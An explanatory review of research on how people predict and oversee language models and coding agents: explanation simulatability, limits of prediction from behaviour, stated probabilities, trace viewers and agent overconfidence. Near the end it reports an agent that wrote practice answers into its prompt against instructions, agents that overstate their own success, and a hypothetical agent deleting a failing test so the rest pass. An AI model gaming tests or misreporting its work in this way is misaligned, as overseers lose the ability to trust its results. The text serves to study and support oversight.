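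In the main study, the better-informed group accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters (p < 0.05). Faulty suggestions also made up a larger share of the suggestions they accepted, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.084). The researchers did not correct these exploratory tests for multiple comparisons. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in the relevance, flow and tone of their letters.

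Native language could also explain the errors, since only 10 of the 24 people in the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 16 of 24 in the other. Rismani and colleagues found no significant effect of native language on whether people accepted faulty suggestions, but they report no such check for errors in the finished letters, which included the writers' own mistakes. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that structural understanding improved oversight, and only weak evidence that it made oversight worse.

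Most participants in both groups told interviewers that they had noticed the errors. Some still let mistakes through even though they knew about this limit of the assistant. Rismani and colleagues suggest that designers put less effort into describing how an assistant works and more into features that mark doubtful suggestions or prompt the writer to reconsider them.

### Whether a model's explanation helps people predict it

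A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will give a fluent explanation. That explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer, but it could still be useful if it helped the user predict what the model would say next. Researchers test this by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read a model's explanation of one answer can predict its answers to altered versions of the question.

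*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example of an explanation that can mislead a reader. Asked whether dolphins swim, a model answers yes and gives the explanation that all aquatic animals swim. The reader infers that it will also answer yes for starfish. If it answers no, the explanation has given her a false picture of the model, although both answers are correct. Such predictions are harder to test for longer texts, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary. A reader told that summaries should include the key event can still predict that a summary of an article on the Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony.

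Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* According to Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, they had language models write the altered questions and ran the test once, with the explanations in view. That design cannot show how much an explanation adds, since a reader may predict just as well without it. Later researchers run the test in two phases. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), *P* is the person or program making the prediction, *x* and *y* are the original question and answer, *x*′ is the altered question and *e* is the explanation:

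Phase 1: *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

Phase 2: *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

The value of the explanation is the accuracy in phase 2 minus the accuracy in phase 1.

Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They chose 50 questions and altered each in seven ways.

| How the researchers altered the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
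| GPT-3.5 rewrote it | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 rewrote it | 46% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3 rewrote it | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| **All questions** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but predictions improved by only two percentage points. With 700 predictions in each phase, a gap of that size could easily be chance if the predictions were independent. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On two kinds of question, people did worse than a coin toss with or without the explanation. Many expected the model to repeat its original answer, which fails when the altered question reverses the condition that mattered.

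The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it gives a criterion they can apply to the next question. One volunteer read that certain programmes give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and applied the same criterion to a question about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when they did not mention the condition that had changed. Some also led people to abandon a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

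Language models that took the same test gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions both answered, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time. Researchers often use models as cheap substitutes for human participants, and these results suggest that such studies can greatly overstate how much explanations help people.

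*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five models as its only predictors, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. It tested explanations from two other models before and after training. The original explanations did not help the predictors. Those produced after training helped the weak predictors and made the strong ones worse, because they contained confident but often wrong claims about which specific changes would have altered the answer.

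The same explanation can improve some predictions and worsen others. Suppose, hypothetically, that anyone who follows it predicts correctly 65 per cent of the time. A predictor who would otherwise score 55 per cent gains ten percentage points, while one who would have scored 80 per cent loses 15. If people respond in the same way, which this experiment did not test, a model's explanation of its own behaviour could harm experienced users' predictions the most.

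### Two agents that act alike until conditions change

A user could ignore explanations and rely on a long record of what an agent has done. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much such a record can reveal about the agent's choices in a new environment. Their assumptions are generous to the observer:

- The agent behaves as if a world model guides it, meaning an internal account of what causes what, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
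- The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and how often each outcome followed each action in the familiar environment.
- The agent is "grounded", which means that its world model correctly predicts the effects of every action in that environment.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to maximise the share of patients who recover. Blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1 and also affects recovery. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways nobody records, such as fitness. The table shows what happens to each type in the familiar environment.

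| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

Suppose treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent. Two agents, A and B, have different world models that both fit these cure rates exactly. Both agents choose treatment 1, and no record of their decisions could distinguish them. But if the hospital starts giving every patient a second drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1, their models predict different results.

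| | Expected recovery with treatment 0 | Expected recovery with treatment 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Agent B | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The agents still agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen these patients at level 1 and the record is compatible with either view. Results from patients who were already at level 1 may not apply to them, since the two groups may differ in the unrecorded ways.

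An observer can still work out the limits of the disagreement. At worst, treatment 1 cures none of the unseen patients, only the 40 per cent of all patients already known to recover with it at level 1. At best, treatment 0 cures all the unseen patients (60 per cent) as well as the 20 per cent known to recover, a total of 80 per cent. An agent could therefore put the advantage of treatment 1 as low as −40 points, as agent B does, or, by the opposite reasoning, as high as +80.

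The observer can rule out an action only if its best case is worse than another action's worst case. In this example, where treatment does not affect blood pressure, she can rule out treatment 0 only when

P₁(level 1 and recovers) > P₀(level 1 and recovers) + P(level 0)

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares of all patients in the record under each treatment. Here 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6, so she can rule out nothing. The left side can never exceed the share of patients at level 1. It follows that she can never rule out a treatment unless more than half the patients were at level 1 before the second drug arrived. If 90 per cent of them had been, and the two recovery figures were 0.75 and 0.30, the condition would hold (0.75 > 0.30 + 0.10), and she would know that the agent would not choose treatment 0.

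Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of condition is both necessary and sufficient for changes that fix a variable at a known value. Whenever it fails, two world models exist that fit the whole record but lead to different choices. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any action. The observer also cannot tell from behaviour whether the agent expects that a patient would have fared equally well had she belonged to a different social group, because every possible record is compatible with a world model that is perfectly fair in this sense.

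Real agents may not meet the assumptions, and relaxing them widens the range. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the medical AI's world model to be slightly wrong about the familiar environment, the lower limit fell from −40 points to −55. When they assumed that the AI pursued its own idea of health, which agreed with at least 90 per cent of recorded recoveries, the limit was −64. If nobody knows how an agent's goal relates to the recorded one, its past behaviour can't be used to predict its choices in the new conditions.

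An observer can narrow the range of possible behaviours by watching the agent in more environments or by learning which variables affect which. The simplest approach is to test the agent under the new conditions, as researchers did with the brittle game-playing agent when they removed an enemy from the board.

### Why more capable models can be more predictable

Smolin and Wilder (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many differently worded questions about the same case. They claim only that describing the model this way may predict its behaviour, not that it has beliefs as people do.

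They tested nine language models in three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases per domain. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision under a stated rule. Many of the rules were equivalent, as these three are for kidney disease:

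- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is above 20 per cent.
- Take a bet that pays four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.
- Decide whether to screen, given that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test.

A model that puts the probability at 30 per cent should say yes every time. To test for such consistency, Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate its belief, *z*, and then predicted the rest. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

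logit P(yes | *z*) = α_j + β_j logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and β_j is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. For the most capable models, this simple formula ranked between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would rank half. Predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula on two domains and applied it to the third, or tried it on a type of rule left out of the fitting. Less capable models were much less consistent. They often needed a higher probability before saying yes when the question took the form of a bet, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models.

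This does not conflict with the limit that Bellot and colleagues proved, which applies to an observer who has only a record of choices under the old conditions. Here the observer also has the model's answers about the case she wants to predict, even in a new domain. The hospital could not distinguish agents A and B from the record alone, but it could ask them how likely patients on the second drug were to recover with treatment 0. If they reported their expectations accurately, A would answer 20 per cent and B 80 per cent.

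Consistency also does not determine what an agent will believe when conditions change. Agents A and B are both perfectly consistent, since each chooses what it expects to work best, yet they disagree about the second drug. Bellot and colleagues consider every world model that fits the record, including some that no real agent is likely to learn. Real agents may therefore be more predictable than the limit suggests, although we cannot prove this of a particular agent from its past behaviour alone.

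The most practical finding for users is that a capable model's stated probability is a good guide to its decisions. In the best models, one such answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Explanations helped people only a little in Hong and Roth's study, perhaps because an explanation has to be applied to a different question, while a probability concerns the case at hand. But Smolin and Wilder predicted what a model would decide, not whether it would be right. A model can be consistently wrong, and the people Vafa and colleagues surveyed needed to know where it would fail.

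A stated probability is also less reliable if the user asks for it in a separate conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times before giving a probability. About half the variation in the probabilities depended on the reasoning that came before them. Predictions of a model's decisions were generally better when the evidence came from the same piece of reasoning as the decision, so a user should ask in the conversation where the model will make the decision. Every decision in this study was a single answer to a single prompt. A coding agent may make hundreds of decisions in an hour, with new reasoning and new information before each one, and its user cannot ask for a probability every time.

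## Displays of what coding agents and other long-running agents did

A user cannot question a coding agent before every decision but can read its trace, which is a record of its actions, tool calls, messages and results in order. Most of the trace comes from a repeated cycle. A control program sends a prompt to the language model, and the model replies with the next action. The program then carries out the action by running a tool, such as a file editor or a set of tests, and includes the tool's output in the next prompt.

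*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) says that agents can now often run for hours or days. A plain log prints everything from such a run in order, so a command that lists a folder can take up more room than the edit that broke the program. Prompts often repeat the same instructions in every cycle. If the agent gives parts of the job to sub-agents, the reader also has to work out which steps belong together. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites research in which the average length of a run ranged from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), depending on the agent. Language models also struggle with raw traces. On TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark cited in *AgentGUI*, leading models located only a small fraction of the errors.

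A log can also omit the information a user needs most. SWE-Agent, an open-source coding agent, edits a copy of the code inside an isolated container and normally gives the user its changes only if it produces a final submission. If the run fails, the user doesn't see the intermediate versions that might show where it went wrong.

### AgentGUI

Zhao and colleagues built AgentGUI for researchers and developers who run several agents at once. It draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. To start a task, the user picks an empty desk and types a prompt. She can then open the task definition, the files the agent has produced, and four views of the run.

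| View | What it shows | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity feed | Reasoning, generated text, tool requests and tool responses, each in a different style | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Overview | A timeline of the run | Which step took longest? |
| Debug terminal | Each call to the language model and the tokens it used | Which step used the most tokens? |
| Console | The commands and code the agent ran | Which command failed? |

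The user can steer an agent by interrupting it with a message or by editing the task definition, which the agent reviews after its current turn. She can also switch to a more powerful model mid-task. An automated manager, itself a language model, can do some of the checking for her. It breaks the task into criteria and judges each one on evidence from the transcript and files. It then marks the task as solved or sends the agent back to work with a report.

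Zhao and colleagues tested whether AgentGUI helped people understand a run by comparing it with Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same kind of agent. Eight participants each studied two recorded runs, one in each interface. In one run the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it refined a prompt for answering medical questions. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each run. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023), and got 93 per cent right with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard (p = 0.031). Part of the difference in accuracy comes from one person who scored 50 per cent with the dashboard, where the other seven averaged about 84 per cent.

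The improvement was most consistent on questions about how the agent had spent its time, which all eight participants answered faster with AgentGUI (p = 0.008, the lowest value the researchers' test can produce with eight people). AgentGUI has a chart for this, while dashboard users had to work it out from message times. However, the quiz told participants where to find the relevant information, so it tested how quickly they could look things up more than whether they knew where to look. The agent's runs had also lasted only 19 to 40 minutes.

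Zhao and colleagues tested the automated manager, not steering by people, on four small models that had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. After a single audit, completion rose from 44 to 78 per cent for one model and from 92 to 98 per cent for the largest. But the scoring program checked only that the files existed. The study also had no comparison group that was simply told to continue, so the second attempt may have helped more than the manager's criticisms.

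### VibeTrace

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, began by interviewing 12 experienced users of coding agents. Most reviewed a run after it had finished, and some watched intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. They doubted the summaries that agents write of their own work, because these list claimed actions without evidence. The researchers therefore built their interface, VibeTrace, around recorded actions. It stores each event as

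*e*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

where *a* is the action, *s* the state in which the agent took it, *o* the output, *t* the time and *r* the resulting state. The software recognises 12 kinds of action, including reading, searching, writing, running a command and asking the user a question. One kind is easy to overlook in a log. When the history of a run becomes too long for the model, the agent compresses it, which may explain why it later ignores an early instruction.

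VibeTrace arranges an agent's actions in a hierarchy. Each user request has its own tab, which contains a card for each subtask or sub-agent. Each card contains a chain of nodes, one for each action. Nodes are larger for actions that took longer, their opacity shows how many tokens the action used, and failed actions are red. The trace is one of five linked panels, and the others show projects, sessions, the conversation and skills. Clicking a node brings up the matching part of the conversation.

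The user can also fork a run, which means returning to an earlier action and continuing from there with a new instruction. One user disliked the look of a meal-planning application his agent had built. He forked the run just before development began, which kept the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to agree on the design with him first. VibeTrace then turned his correction into a skill, a set of written instructions that the agent loads for similar tasks. On a later project, the agent asked about the design before building anything. Skills save users from repeating themselves, but they also change the agent's behaviour, so the skills panel shows where each one came from and when it applies.

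In a controlled study, 20 people with experience of coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about ten excerpts from real runs. Each person saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five as the ordinary terminal output of OpenCode, the agent on which VibeTrace runs. They got 95 per cent right with VibeTrace and 76 per cent with the terminal, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100, both significant differences. But the researchers had selected the excerpts, so participants did not have to find the important part of a long run. Eight other users tried the whole system on real tasks and gave it a high usability score (85.9 out of 100), which does not measure understanding.

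### Tracing a failed task to its cause

One of these eight users asked his agent to compare two ways of building a chat application's interface and present the results as a web page. The agent gave each one to a separate sub-agent, but no page appeared.

| What the user examines | What he finds | What he can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The shape of the trace | Two branches, with three red nodes in the second | The problem is probably in the second branch |
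| The first red node | The web search tool refused a request because of a rate limit, but later searches worked | This error did no lasting damage |
| The second red node | The system rejected a command because its argument list was too long | The agent had tried to save its notes by putting the whole text into one command |
| The third red node | The agent called a tool for writing files, and the call was invalid | It could not save its work this way either |
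| The final node | A summary attributes both failures to the lack of a write tool | He should give the agent write access |

Someone who read the log from the top and stopped at the first error would have blamed the rate limit. The trace helped the user see that the searches had recovered and that the other two errors shared a cause. But he got the final diagnosis from a summary at the end of the run, the kind of account the interviewees distrusted. He could check it by looking up which tools the agent had, then granting write access and running the task again.

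### Finding a fact and explaining a failure

A person may be able to find out what an agent did but not explain why it failed. Hutter and Pradel tested both abilities with AgentStepper. It displays a run as two parallel chats, one between the control program and the language model and the other between the control program and its tools. It also lists every intermediate change to the code. Developers can pause the agent, advance it one step at a time and edit its prompts.

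Twelve computer science students took part, half of them PhD candidates. Six used AgentStepper, and six read the raw logs in an ordinary code editor. On 14 questions about one run, such as which software packages the agent had installed, the two groups had almost the same median scores, 67 and 64 per cent. Participants then looked for the bugs that had made two other agents fail. People with AgentStepper succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for people with logs.

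Three of five people using AgentStepper found each bug, compared with one of six using logs. Hutter and Pradel report the difference as significant for each bug, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24, Fisher's exact test). The result is still a reason to score bug finding separately from factual questions, since a quiz about facts alone would have made AgentStepper look almost useless.

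| Interface | Finding a fact | Explaining a failure | Predicting the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | Most of the questions | Two or three debugging questions per run | Not tested |
| VibeTrace | Tested | Tested, but the overall score combines it with other questions | Not tested |
| AgentStepper | 14 questions | Two bugs | Not tested |

Other tools focus on explaining failures. *DiLLS* (2026) summarises multi-agent systems at three levels, from broad activities down to single operations. In a study with 12 AI developers, it helped participants identify failures more efficiently and confidently. *MUSE* (2026) points out that most such tools are for people who build agents, so other users have to translate low-level events into an understanding of their own project. The MUSE system, designed for people who use agents to analyse data, updates a summary while the agent works and lets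 users give feedback at any time.

### Predicting the next run

Understanding one run may not be enough to predict another, because an agent can behave differently when it repeats the same task. Suppose a user initially considers every success rate equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* runs, her estimate of the chance that the next run will succeed should be

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, one success in one run gives an estimated 67 per cent chance that the next run will succeed, and nine successes in nine runs give 91 per cent. A user can learn more from a single trace if it reveals a lasting cause. An agent without a write tool will probably fail again whenever it has to save a file, while a rate limit may not recur. Researchers could test whether people see this difference by asking them to predict whether the same request would fail again, and whether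 it would fail with write access, then running each version several times to check the predictions.

Some recent tools make it easier to compare runs. *InconLens* (2026) is meant to show how and why an agent's behaviour varies when it repeats a task. Earlier debuggers did not show this because they dealt with individual runs. *Agent ATO* (2026) turns console logs into timelines of an agent's operations and compares repeated runs of the same task in two case studies. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) draws a graph of how an agent navigates, modifies and validates code, and can summarise these phases across many runs.

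Agents have consistent habits that users can learn. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analysed 143,209 traces and found that agents with nearly equal success rates could work in reproducibly different ways. These differences remained recognisable across code repositories and programming languages. A user might notice, for example, that one agent usually runs the tests before editing, but she would need to see many runs to be sure.

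A statistical model can also estimate the chance of success on a new task. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, adapted item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the theory says that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ))

where θ is ability and *b* is difficulty. If ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, the chance of success is 73 per cent. Ge and colleagues estimate difficulty from material such as the problem statement, the code and the tests, and ability from the agent's language model and control program. This could help a user decide whether to delegate a task, but it would not tell her what the agent might do to her files if it failed.

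Asking an agent to estimate its own success is less reliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents that succeeded on 22 per cent of tasks predicted success on 77 per cent. Agents' estimates before starting tended to distinguish successes from failures better than their estimates after reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Agents gave the most realistic estimates when prompted to look for bugs.

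### What people expect of agents

Users also bring expectations from working with people and with ordinary software. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who built and used systems of several agents. Many described the agents as a team of specialists, such as a product manager and an engineer. Others compared them to tradespeople building a house, or to small software functions with predictable outputs.

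These comparisons can mislead users. Someone who thinks of the agents as a team may expect them to catch one another's mistakes, while someone who thinks of them as software functions may expect the same result every time. Interviewees reported that one agent's error could feed into another's work, that agents got stuck in unproductive loops, and that adding agents made the system less predictable. If five agents each do their part correctly 95 per cent of the time and none corrects another, the final result will be right only about 77 per cent of the time. Technical users wanted to trace what the agents passed to one another, and one suggested showing it as a group chat or a diagram. The study did not test whether people with more accurate comparisons supervised agents better.

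Expectations also affect the instructions people write. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (*Compass vs Railway Tracks*, 2026) asked 16 professionals with extensive AI experience to write two briefs for a project lasting several months, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. The AI briefs averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the human ones. People gave their colleague a goal and room to explore, but gave the AI templates, lists of sources and rules about when to stop and report. One participant feared that an AI told to "use a database" would choose one far too hard to maintain, but trusted a colleague to pick a simpler one.

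Nobody carried out these briefs, so the study shows what participants believed about AI but not whether the extra instructions would have helped. Some of the reports participants requested would have been easier to check than others. One participant wanted a document with prototypes and screen recordings, updated every 24 hours. Another wanted a daily account that included whether the AI's thinking had changed.

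### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

The reasoning in a trace is also text from the language model and, like a chatbot's explanation of its answer, may not reflect what led to the action. AI developers discuss this problem in terms of monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its written reasoning and other evidence. If the reasoning is unreliable, a display that shows it next to each action may lead users to stop checking too early.

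However, users can check recorded actions and outcomes independently. In one run from the AgentGUI study, the agent's prompt scored 100 per cent on practice questions and 42 per cent on the final test. The agent had written the practice answers into the prompt, against its instructions. A user can discover this by opening the file, whatever reason the agent gave. In another run, the agent noticed that it was doing the same thing and rewrote the prompt. A user could confirm the rewrite by comparing versions of the file.

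Even a tool's response can be false. In Hutter and Pradel's study, one bug kept a repair agent's changes from reaching the code, although the tool reported success. AgentStepper's list of code changes let users see that nothing had changed. Where possible, users should check the files themselves as well as the tool's message and the agent's statement.

These checks show what happened but often not why. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test. The trace records the deletion, but it may not show whether the agent treated the test as obsolete or took the quickest way to make the remaining tests pass. Yan and colleagues present forking as a way to correct an agent, but a user could also test an explanation by forking the run just before the deletion and removing the instruction that all tests must pass. If the agent deletes the test in eight of ten forks with the instruction and in one of ten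 without it, the instruction is probably part of the cause. This takes 20 extra runs, so it makes sense only for a failure that would be harmful if it happened again.
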